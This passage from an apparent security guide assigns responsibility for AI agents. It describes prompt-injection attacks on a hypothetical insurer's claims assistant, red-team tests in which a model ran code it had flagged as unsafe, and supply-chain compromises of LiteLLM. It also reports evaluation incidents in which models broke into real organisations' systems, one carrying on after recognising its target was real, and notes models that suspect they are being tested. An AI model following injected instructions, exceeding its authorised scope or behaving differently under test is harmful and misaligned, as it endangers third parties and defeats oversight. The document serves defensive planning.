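The study doesn't show that prompt injection is rare. An advisory typically records a fault that a project can correct in its code, so maintainers may not file one when a model follows a malicious instruction. The sample is also uneven. All 21 application advisories came from ten of the 89 projects, and 18 of the 29 framework advisories came from one framework, vLLM. A project with many advisories may simply be more open about its flaws. The study left out closed commercial products.

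Repairs took an average of 234 days in the applications and 504 in the frameworks, by rough estimate. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues counted from the release of a faulty version, not from the discovery of the fault. When an advisory didn't say which version introduced a fault, they assumed it had been there since the first release. They did this for nearly half of the framework flaws. A few old faults also raise the application average, since the median was only 41 days. Four flaws, all of high or critical severity, still had no patch when the study ended. An integrator that builds on these frameworks depends on someone installing the patches after release, and on limits that still hold while no patch exists.

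### If integrators lack the expertise

A small software firm may know how to build a claims assistant without knowing how to isolate a process or write a policy for tool calls. Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents have become too complex for typical developers and users to secure. They want researchers to provide "plug-and-play" tools, such as a hardened sandbox that an integrator can add with a simple API call. Suppliers could go further and turn these protections on by default, so that the integrator must deliberately allow each connection and permission.

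Their second test supports this. It examined a platform where customers could build an agent from ready-made tools and publish it at a public address. The platform's makers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into real use. The testers ran their own code on the platform's servers and found unrestricted outbound connections, security certificates, and data left over from earlier sessions. The model once identified the code it had to write as possibly unsafe, but still wrote and ran it. Even an expert customer could not have fixed the isolation of those servers, so that duty belonged to the platform's makers.

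Optional protections are less effective. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It offers sandboxes and lists of permitted users and tools, but its main session runs outside the sandbox by default, with all the privileges of the person who installed it. Permissions apply at four levels, with complicated rules about which level prevails, so users without security expertise can easily weaken them by mistake.

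This evidence comes from only two tests, which the IBM team carried out with permission, and a design review of one open-source product, so it can't show how secure agents are in general. For the GitHub assistant, the testers had the source code, though they say a determined attacker could have managed without it. The team didn't test whether ready-made tools would reduce successful attacks. Suppliers that compete on ease of use also have a reason to relax secure defaults, because a new customer whose first agent can't reach the internet may conclude that the product is broken.

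Suppliers should still be responsible for the technical part. One supplier can build a sandbox properly for thousands of integrators, and it controls the servers the sandbox runs on. But it can't know which claims belong to which policyholder, or that a false telephone number could divert a payment. The integrator has to make decisions that depend on such details with the operator, and it should answer for any default it loosens. Another row in the responsibility table can list each protection the integrator switched off, the reason, and the person at the insurer who agreed.

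Expertise also has limits as a defence. Microsoft has far more security specialists than the insurer's software firm, yet EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier and filters. A small firm is unlikely to write better filters, but it can leave out unnecessary tools without knowing anything about prompt injection.

### The insurer's assistant before and after

Suppose the software firm's prototype relies on its system prompt, and the insurer holds 200,000 claims. A fraudster sends a repair estimate with hidden instructions, and the model follows them when a policyholder asks about her claim. The table shows how much those instructions could affect before and after the firm adds the controls.

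| Control | In the prototype | What the injection could reach | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's permissions | One account reads every claim | Medical letters from any of the 200,000 claims | Only this policyholder's claims |
| Limited tools | Free-form database queries and updates | Any field the account can alter | Functions to read a claim and propose new contact details |
| Check on each call | None | Any query the model writes | The harness refuses calls for other people's claims |
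| Outbound connections | Any address; answers may show outside images and links | A server the fraudster controls | The insurer's systems and the model's API; no outside images or links |
| Secrets | Database password in the assistant's environment | A login that works without the assistant | Short-lived keys, which the model never sees |
| Approval | Contact details change at once | A false number on the policyholder's file | The change waits until staff ring the old number |

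The model is still as likely to follow instructions injected into the estimate, but the permission check alone cuts the number of policyholders whose records one injection can expose from 200,000 to one.

The fraudster can still influence what the assistant writes. The assistant might tell the policyholder to call a "claims helpline" that the fraudster runs, and none of the controls in the table would stop this, because the assistant is allowed to show her text. The harness could remove every telephone number that isn't on the insurer's list, but this would also remove her garage's real number.

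The permission check protects less when the insurer's staff use the assistant. If a claims handler can open 3,000 files, the same estimate puts all 3,000 at risk. The firm can reduce that to one by limiting each session to the claim the handler is working on. Handlers would then have to compare suspicious claims without the assistant, and the head of claims may want it mainly for those comparisons. In that case, the firm could build a separate comparison tool that reads only the insurer's own structured records, such as dates and amounts, and not the letters and estimates that strangers wrote.

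## What the operator must do after release

The software firm designed its controls for the insurer's assistant as it was at release. Within a few months, a claims handler may move to another department and keep her access, the model developer may loosen a filter, and a researcher may find a flaw in one of the assistant's libraries. None of these events produces an error message, so the insurer has to look for them. The insurer can't do all the work itself, because the firm runs the application and holds the cloud account.

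### The recurring work

The intervals in this table are suggestions. A company that changes its agents every week would need shorter ones.

| Task | When | Who does it for the assistant | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the inventory | At every new agent, tool or supplier, and every quarter | Insurer's IT department, using the firm's component list | Compare it with accounts, invoices and network traffic |
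| Confirm the named owner | Every quarter, and when the owner changes job | Head of claims | The owner switches the assistant off and on again |
| Review access | Every quarter, and when the assistant's task changes | Claims department | Each remaining permission has a current use |
| Rotate credentials | On a schedule, and at once after a suspected leak | The firm for cloud and model keys; the insurer for the claims database | The old key no longer works |
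| Patch | When a security fix appears | The firm | Compare the running version with the fixed one |
| Keep and read logs | Continuously | The firm supplies them; the insurer's staff read them | Staff can reconstruct a conversation picked at random |
| Retest | After a change to the model, prompt, tools or data | The firm and the insurer | The results name the version now in use |
| Withdraw access | At retirement | Both | Logins with the old accounts fail |

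Rotating a credential means replacing a password or key and disabling the old one. The operator can check whether the old one still works by trying it, since a closed ticket shows only that somebody meant to make the change.

Logs also need protection. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes includes a user's access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, in a response, so software that records responses may store the token too. In the attack the article describes, the intruders also used an engineer's account to delete records of their actions. The firm should therefore strip secrets from the logs and store a copy where the accounts that run the assistant can't delete it.

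Withdrawing access is easy to forget because nobody complains when an unused assistant can still open claims files. The insurer has to close the assistant's account in the claims database, and the firm has to cancel the assistant's cloud role and model key. Someone also has to delete the search index, which may hold copies of the documents.

### Finding the systems that nobody listed

An inventory entry should record the assistant's purpose, owner, accounts, model version, tools, data and components. The entry is fairly quick to write once somebody knows the system exists.

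Often nobody keeps a complete list of the agents in use. According to Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report, 29 per cent of employees have used agents at work without their employer's approval. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found unknown agents in 82 per cent of enterprises. Records of known agents may also be scattered. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don’t follow the same rules* describes registries split among identity providers, internal databases and outside platforms.

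The insurer's IT department can compare its list of agents with the accounts in its login system, its invoices for AI services and its outbound network traffic to model APIs. If an agent appears in the traffic but not on the list, someone has to take responsibility for it or shut it down.

A product can contain components that its operator doesn't know about. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to many developers' models and stores the keys for them. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports the security company Check Point's warning that many platforms and internal tools contain LiteLLM, so a company may be running it without having installed it. The inventory therefore has to include components inside other components, and the insurer can get that list only from its suppliers.

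### Who answers when an agent misbehaves

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance asked another 228 IT and security professionals who would be responsible for an agent's unintended action. Fifteen per cent did not know, according to *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). The Alliance also asked which team had primary ownership of agents' identity and access.

| Answer | Owns agents' identity and access | Responsible for an unintended action |
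|---|---|---|
| Security or IT | 47% (security 28%, IT 19%) | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity and access team | 9% | Not reported |
| Business or product owner | Not reported | 18% |
| Several teams together | Not reported | 9% |
| The user who started the agent | Not reported | 6% |
| No clear owner, or unsure | 9% (no clear owner) | 15% (unsure) |

Security and IT teams control AI agents' access more often than they are accountable for the consequences. If the gap is real, some developers and business owners are accountable for agents whose permissions another team sets. That arrangement would fail the test of whether the accountable party can change the component. Baron gives only totals for each question, so the number of organisations in this position is unknown.

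The answers about routine work are less reassuring. A third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation rotated agents' credentials, and another 9 per cent said it did so rarely or never. Yet 64 per cent were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. When Baron asked how they would do it, 21 per cent said they had only manual methods and 7 per cent said they had no clear method.

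Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. It benefits if access looks badly managed, although that doesn't make the answers false. The sample probably wasn't random. Even if it were, with 228 respondents the 15 per cent would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the order of security and development teams could easily reverse. Some respondents who were unsure may have no agents, since 18 per cent of all respondents reported using none.

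Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from* (2026) has a headline that goes further than its data. When asked, 32 per cent said they could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The headline figure for those who cannot includes everyone else, presumably even people who chose a middling answer.

The main problem with self-reports is that respondents can describe only what they know and believe, and better sampling would not solve it. They can't count agents they haven't found, and they may believe that a key has been disabled when it still works. They may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a later survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents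 exceed their permissions and 47 per cent had had a security incident involving an agent. Without records of the underlying events, nobody can tell how far the two groups overlap or how serious the cases were.

None of these surveys can show that naming an owner prevents harm. A more useful study would measure how quickly organisations revoke a test agent's access when asked without warning, and compare those that had a named owner with those that didn't.

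### Agents without a human sponsor

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, counts agents among the identities a company has to defend, alongside people and ordinary applications. Mondaq quotes the report's rule that "No environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it." Microsoft says that agents are multiplying faster than companies can list them, that companies rarely revoke their access, and that nobody is accountable when an agent acts on its own.

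Microsoft's product guidance asks for each agent to have a separate identity and a human sponsor. Microsoft also recommends permissions that expire and automatic reviews over the agent's life. The advice is sensible, but Microsoft sells identity software, and Mondaq cites no figure for how many agents lack a sponsor. The report is evidence that a large supplier sees the problem, but weaker evidence of how common it is.

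Microsoft also calls heavy reliance on human review "a systemic risk", because attackers can often manipulate the system that triggers the review. In the insurer's case, the harness should require confirmation for every change of telephone number, whatever the model outputs. Staff can check this on a test account by telling the assistant to skip the confirmation.

Malicious links passing through the outputs of models and tools made up 52 per cent of the attacks that Microsoft observed over 90 days on AI systems in its Azure cloud. Staff who read the assistant's logs could reasonably start by checking the links.

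Mondaq suggests that boards receive figures on agents' permissions and on how long it takes to revoke them. The insurer can measure revocation time by having the head of claims order a shutdown on a Sunday evening and timing how long the assistant's login to the claims database takes to stop working. If the head of claims, as the assistant's sponsor, can't reach anyone who can shut it down, the sponsor has no practical authority over it.

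### Replacing the model is a security change

Developers retire hosted models, and the replacement may behave differently even if the rest of the application stays the same. For example, it may choose different tools or interpret the system prompt more loosely. A newer model isn't safer in every respect, as Opus 5.5's low refusal rate in Anthropic's agent tests showed.

Suppose that on 1 March the developer announces that it will retire the assistant's model on 30 April. The notice goes to the software firm, which holds the account, so the insurer learns of it only if the firm passes it on. If the message sits in an engineer's inbox for three weeks, the insurer loses about a third of the notice period.

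The firm then reruns its technical tests, including attempts to make forbidden tool calls and read another policyholder's claim. It can also feed stored conversations to the old and new models and compare the tool calls they propose, without carrying them out. The insurer has to check what the firm can't judge, such as whether the new model explains an excess correctly or hands a distressed caller to a person. The independent testers repeat their attacks on the whole system. How extensively they test depends on what the assistant can do.

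Until 30 April, the firm can delay the switch, and the insurer can refuse to accept a model that fails its tests. After that date, only the developer can keep the old model running. If the new one still isn't ready, the insurer can shut down the assistant and have staff answer the questions, or let it run with fewer permissions. The insurer should decide which before the notice arrives, because if it waits until 29 April, it will probably choose whatever keeps the service open. A firm that runs open weights on its own machines can postpone the change for as long as it likes, but it also keeps the old model's weaknesses.

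A hosted model can also change but keep the same name. The developer may adjust a filter, or send some requests to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. If the developer offers a fixed version, the firm should use it instead of a general name that always points to the newest version. The firm should also store the version identifier returned with each answer, if there is one.

Neither step reveals a change that the developer doesn't label. To detect one, the firm can send the assistant the same questions and planted instructions every day. One different answer means little, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic, but a lasting shift in how often it follows the planted instructions calls for a full retest. The developer owes its customers notice of such a change, but the firm is best placed to detect an unannounced one. The insurer should decide whether the assistant can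 keep altering records until the retest is complete.

Ordinary software has the same problem with names. In October 2026, companies that asked for the "latest" or "main-stable" build of LiteLLM received one containing malware.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM attracts attackers because it holds many keys in one place. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded a credential-stealing version to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, and they added another version 13 minutes later. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

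A user discovered the attack by luck. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a code editor plug-in that depended on LiteLLM had installed the new version. A bug in the malware then made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. Without the bug, discovery might have taken much longer.

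FutureSearch, which makes an AI research product, reported the malware to PyPI and to LiteLLM's maintainers. But someone using the owner's account closed the public report as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. An operator that checked only the project's own page could have concluded there was nothing to fix. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, passed the warning to a public security mailing list the same day, so operators could still learn of the malware there.

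LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. That would put the quarantine before FutureSearch's discovery, so either the figure or Integrity360's time is wrong. The notice tells anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and operators should use that longer window.

The cause is also uncertain. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever LiteLLM built its software. The scanner shared an environment with long-lived publishing keys, and LiteLLM hadn't specified which version to use. But BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found only a clean version of Trivy in the build logs it sampled. However the attackers got in, LiteLLM was responsible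 for leaving publishing keys where a scanner could read them.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were not affected, because the image pins its components, which means it uses one named version of each and ignores newer ones until somebody changes the setting.

### Pinned versions also need patches

After the attack, LiteLLM checked earlier releases up to 1.82.6 and published a list of "verified safe versions". The listed versions contained no malware, but NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* shows that every release from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7 had a serious flaw. Without logging in, anyone who could reach the gateway could use SQL injection to read its database, including the keys. In late March, Dholakia and Jaff had written that, on the evidence they had then, no such unauthenticated attack was possible. A firm that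 followed LiteLLM's advice and stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but was still exposed to SQL injection.

LiteLLM released the fix on 19 April. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours after the advisory entered a global database. The attacker went straight to the tables that hold keys, though Sysdig saw no sign of theft. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and gave federal agencies until 11 May to deal with it.

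Version 1.83.7 also closed a flaw that let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's server. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that attackers did not need a key if they exploited a separate fault in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM depends on. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw on 8 June. A firm that updated in April closed both LiteLLM flaws before CISA listed either.

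That firm still had to update again. *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another flaw that let strangers reach the tools connected to a gateway. INCIBE published the entry on 8 July, and version 1.84.0 fixes the flaw. According to CyberExperts, CISA listed the flaw on 2 September, with a deadline of 16 September.

CISA's catalogue helps operators find overdue fixes, but it is a poor guide to when to patch because CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. Microsoft's report puts the median time from discovering a flaw to weaponising it at well below 24 hours. The catalogue's deadlines also don't bind private companies.

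The firm can pin every component and still install security fixes quickly. It can wait a few days before taking routine updates, but install security fixes as soon as it has read the advisory and run a short test. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases of March and October, since PyPI removed each of them within hours. If an urgent fix breaks the assistant, the insurer has to accept an interruption, and the firm needs to know in advance who at the insurer can agree to one.

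### A leaked key and the October compromise

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October, so operators who checked the signature would have found it valid.

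The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's root-cause analysis. On 27 May, somebody put the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to get the access token of the organisation's owner, and then those of two engineers. Early in the week of 21 October, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the malicious release and another to approve it.

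The malicious version had about 49,000 downloads, although that figure can include automated builds and repeat downloads by one company. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. A theft can still matter months later. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

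The delays in these cases had different owners.

| Delay | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious March upload to its discovery | 69 minutes | LiteLLM or PyPI, by checking new releases |
| Fix for the SQL injection to CISA's listing | 19 days | Each integrator, by installing the fix without waiting |
| Fix for the command flaw to CISA's listing | 50 days | Each integrator |
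| Publication of the tool-access flaw to CISA's listing | 56 days | Each integrator |
| Leak of the master key to its misuse | 136 days | LiteLLM, by trying the key after marking it for revocation |
| October theft of credentials to their first known use | About 4.5 hours | Whoever owned each credential, by replacing it the same day |

For the insurer's assistant, "each integrator" means the software firm. If LiteLLM is part of a product that the insurer bought from another vendor, that vendor has to install the fix. The insurer can only ask for the version number or disconnect the product.

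### What commercial users owe maintainers

LiteLLM is a commercial project with a chief executive and paying customers. It was still advertising for a security engineer in March but had a director of security by October. Other components may have one or two maintainers working unpaid in the evenings on code that thousands of companies use.

A volunteer who publishes code for free usually promises nothing about its quality and has never heard of the insurer. The volunteer can repair the code but can't see the assistant, and loses nothing when the assistant fails. The software firm, which chose the component and can replace it, therefore remains accountable for it. If the insurer's table named the volunteer instead, the insurer would have nobody to hold to account.

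The firm also owes the volunteer help, partly out of fairness and partly because it would otherwise have to maintain the code itself. It should report flaws privately, with a proposed fix if it can write one, and contribute money or engineers' time to the components it couldn't easily replace. FutureSearch's public analysis in March and other users' scripts for finding affected builds helped people who hadn't paid for either.

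Anyone who can publish code that other people's machines install automatically has some duties to those people. Even an unpaid maintainer should protect the publishing account, cancel leaked keys and tell users promptly about a compromise. A maintainer who can't manage this should say so, so that users can help or stop using the software. A company that sells a version of its open-source software has less excuse for neglecting these duties.

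Paying doesn't guarantee any of it, as the October attack showed. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM had widened its release rights so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day. Commercial users who press a small team for daily fixes may unknowingly be asking it to drop a safeguard. Paying can still bring some protection. According to LiteLLM, the attack did not reach enterprise customers who used its private registry. The firm could get some of the same protection by keeping its own store of approved versions and installing only from that.

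## Commissioning and running security tests

The insurer has to order a security test of its assistant before launch and again after every important change. The model developer and the software firm also run tests, but they test different things, so the insurer could have clean reports from both even if nobody has tried to break into its own system.

### Testing the model, the application and the live service

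In a model test, testers send hostile text to the model and count how often it does what the attacker wants. In an application test, they also attack the harness, the document search and the tools, usually in a copy of the system filled with invented claims. In a live test, they attack the service that policyholders use, with its real accounts, permissions and staff.

| | Model test | Application test | Live test |
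|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Developer, or a public institute by agreement with it | Software firm, at each release | Insurer |
| What access the tester needs | The exact version due for release, and control over which safeguards are on | Source code, system diagram, test accounts and a separate copy of the system | Ordinary accounts, dummy claims, and a contact who can stop the test |
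| Who receives the findings | Developer, which owes its customers a summary | Software firm and insurer; the developer too if the model is at fault | Insurer's security chief, who passes each finding to the component's owner |
| Who must act | Developer | Software firm | The component's owner, or the insurer if its permissions or procedures are at fault |

IBM's work on the GitHub assistant was an application test. Eykholt and colleagues had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and they attacked an isolated copy to avoid disrupting customers. They sent the findings to the people responsible and then asked the development team which protections it had relied on. Any company that commissions a test can ask the same question, which takes little time and shows which assumptions the team would otherwise carry into its next product.

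A copy can differ from the real system in important ways. For example, the assistant's account might be able to open only 50 invented claims in the copy, but all 200,000 claims in the real system. A short live test with two dummy policyholders would show whether either can read the other's claim. Even for this test, the insurer needs written permission from three other companies, because the attack passes through the firm's application, the cloud supplier's machines and the developer's API.

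### How a passed model test turns into a passed system test

Suppose the developer reports no successful injections in 300 attempts. The software firm writes "tested against prompt injection" in its sales brochure, and the insurer's project manager marks security testing as complete. None of them has lied, but the developer's test did not include a claims database. If the firm forgot to check who owns a claim, a policyholder could type in her neighbour's claim number and read his medical letters. She could do this without prompt injection, and the model would have no information showing that the request was improper.

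IBM's second test, of the platform for building agents, found a clearer case. The platform had a debugging page where users could run their own tools without going through the model, so even a model that refused every malicious request would have made no difference.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta had a similar problem with its Muse assistant, a flaw that could have let a user reach the company's sensitive internal databases. A "VM escape" is a way out of the virtual machine that isolates a program, so the fault lay in the software around the model.

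A firm may also mistake a passed application test for evidence that the model itself is hard to fool. An assistant with two narrow tools may pass the test even though its model is easy to fool, and the firm may then give it access to email because it passed.

A test report should therefore begin by listing the model version and the active safeguards, tools, data and accounts used in the test. If the tools, data and accounts differ from the insurer's, the report is evidence only for the model row of the table.

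### What 300 clean attempts prove

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the largest *p* that would still produce no successes at least 5 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

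If 300 attempts produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But a system with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 10 attacks at that rate | In 100 attacks |
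|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | About 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If fraudsters send the insurer 300 hostile repair estimates in a year and the true success rate is 1 per cent, it should expect about three to succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 95 per cent. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. A program can make that many attempts if each only involves sending text to a model, but this isn't feasible if a person has to phone the claims department each time.

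### Why adaptive attackers break the arithmetic

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. But a rate of 1 per cent could mean that every hostile sentence works once in a hundred tries, or that one sentence in a hundred works every time. In the second case, repeating a sentence that fails will never help, but a fraudster who finds one that works can put it in every estimate he sends.

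Anthropic's older results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that repeated attack attempts can be far from independent. Single attempts on the graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate of at least one success was 78.6 per cent, probably because some test situations were much harder to attack than others.

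Testing with a fixed list of attacks understates the risk from an adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt in light of the last one. IBM's testers found that the GitHub assistant gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed. Anyone could also practise in their own repository before attacking a more valuable one. An attacker's first attempt on the real target might then be their thousandth overall, and far more likely to succeed than any attack on the tester's list.

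It helps to count attackers as well as attempts. Suppose the 300 failed attempts came from 20 skilled testers who each had 15 tries and could learn from their failures. If each tester counts as one trial, no successes in 20 means the success rate could plausibly be as high as about 14 per cent per attacker, compared with 1 per cent per attempt. The larger figure is more relevant to an insurer worried about a determined fraudster. Even that figure is optimistic if the testers all know the same tricks or if the fraudster has more than 15 tries.

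Other models besides Fable 5.2 can suspect they are being tested. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* discloses that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found the highest rate of such awareness it had observed in any model in Muse Spark. Making more attempts of the same kind wouldn't correct for this awareness.

### Who accepts the risk that remains

Meta released Muse Spark while acknowledging that the model was susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injections when working as an agent. Meta can accept that risk for its own assistant, but an insurer that builds on the model has to decide for itself whether to accept it, because its policyholders would bear the harm.

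The tester shouldn't make this decision for the insurer. It can report what it attacked and what happened, but it can't switch the assistant off, doesn't know what a false telephone number costs, and won't compensate the policyholder. If the project can't launch without the tester's signature, the tester will also be under pressure to sign.

At the insurer, the head of claims should accept the risk of altered contact details, with advice from the security chief. The signed record might state that up to 1 per cent of simple attacks could succeed, that a persistent attacker may succeed more often, and that staff ring the old number before making any change. The acceptance should lapse when the firm replaces the model or adds a tool.

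### The tester as a source of risk

Testers may hold unreleased models, access keys, records of conversations and a list of unfixed weaknesses, all of which would be useful to thieves. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

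A test can also harm people who have no connection with it. Developers measure how well their models can attack computers to learn which safeguards a release needs. In a common format called capture the flag, the model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations while taking such tests.

### Four developers and one contractor

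Irregular, an Israeli company, builds and runs security tests for several developers. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations from Irregular's test environment. OpenAI, Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents in tests run by Irregular.

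Different companies were responsible for the scope and the configuration. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional target companies, one of which shared its name with a real web domain. For its own tests, Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the model it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. The model did have internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

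| Developer | Who alerted the developer | Who told the organisations affected | How the public learned | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nobody; its own review found the incidents on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic, which began on 27 July | Its own post, 30 July | Mainly an operational failure, which it would fix as if it alone were responsible |
| OpenAI | Irregular, on 29 July | OpenAI says they know, but not who told them | Its own post, 4 August | A misconfiguration, with no sophisticated escape |
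| Meta | Irregular | Irregular says it made sure they knew | A news report in early August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Irregular, in late July | Google says it made sure they knew | A news report on 18 September | Gemini stopped by itself each time |

Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July and then found that other customers' tests had the same fault. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two it could reach had noticed nothing.

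In its statement, Meta blamed its contractor for the incident. Meta also promised a full retrospective, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. A source quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* says the model changed the hacked company's internal systems, so the damage may have gone beyond a brief intrusion. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) rejected misconfigured sandboxes as an excuse and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

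Google's explanation is the weakest. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems, in one case by guessing a password. Stopping was better than what Claude Opus 4.7 did, which was to carry on after recognising that its target was real, but it is a poor substitute for a test environment that the model cannot leave.

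Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents have more to do with managing a supplier than with models escaping control. This fits the evidence on how the incidents started but leaves out the developers' part. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have tested the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the tests. A security executive interviewed in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) similarly objects to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from whoever configured the agent's permissions. His objection is reasonable, although he works for a company that sells security products.

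The accounts also conflict on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic reported that each of its three incidents involved a different one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's post didn't give the total number of incidents. A customer of Irregular couldn't tell from the post whether its own tests had been affected.

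### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. In Mint's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure, and says the fix is straightforward. Developers can relieve some of that pressure by giving testers the model earlier or releasing it later.

The failures were also rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, so a reviewer who read 300 runs at random would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing one. Irregular adds that the failures usually began after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of attacks because the task was to attack.

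Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The July review had left out a set of tests with internet access and so missed the incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

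The UK AI Security Institute caught a related problem much faster. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave models internet access, to imitate a real attacker, and told them which networks to attack. It didn't tell them how they could use the internet, and it later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the intended scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another developer's models caused the rest. The test began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained the activity about an hour later but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August.

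The tests differed, so the comparison proves little by itself. Still, monitoring the network avoids Irregular's problem of distinguishing permitted attacks from forbidden ones in the logs. If a test should have no outside connections, any outside connection is a reason to stop the test.

### A checklist for authorisation, isolation, stopping and notification

The company that commissions a test should be accountable for all of it, even if a contractor runs it, because the company chose to have the system attacked and can call the test off. The contractor should be responsible for the environment it builds. Each row of the table below addresses a weakness in the cases above.

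| | Settle before the test | Accountable party | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | List the systems the tester may attack, forbid all others, and state how it may use any internet connection | Commissioner, with written consent from each system's owner | Look up every name and address again on the day of the test |
| Authorisation | Record which safeguards are off and why | Commissioner | Compare the record with the running system |
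| Isolation | Block outside connections in the network, whatever the prompt says | Tester | The commissioner tries to reach an outside address before the first run |
| Isolation | Use invented data and keys that expire | Tester | The keys fail after the test |
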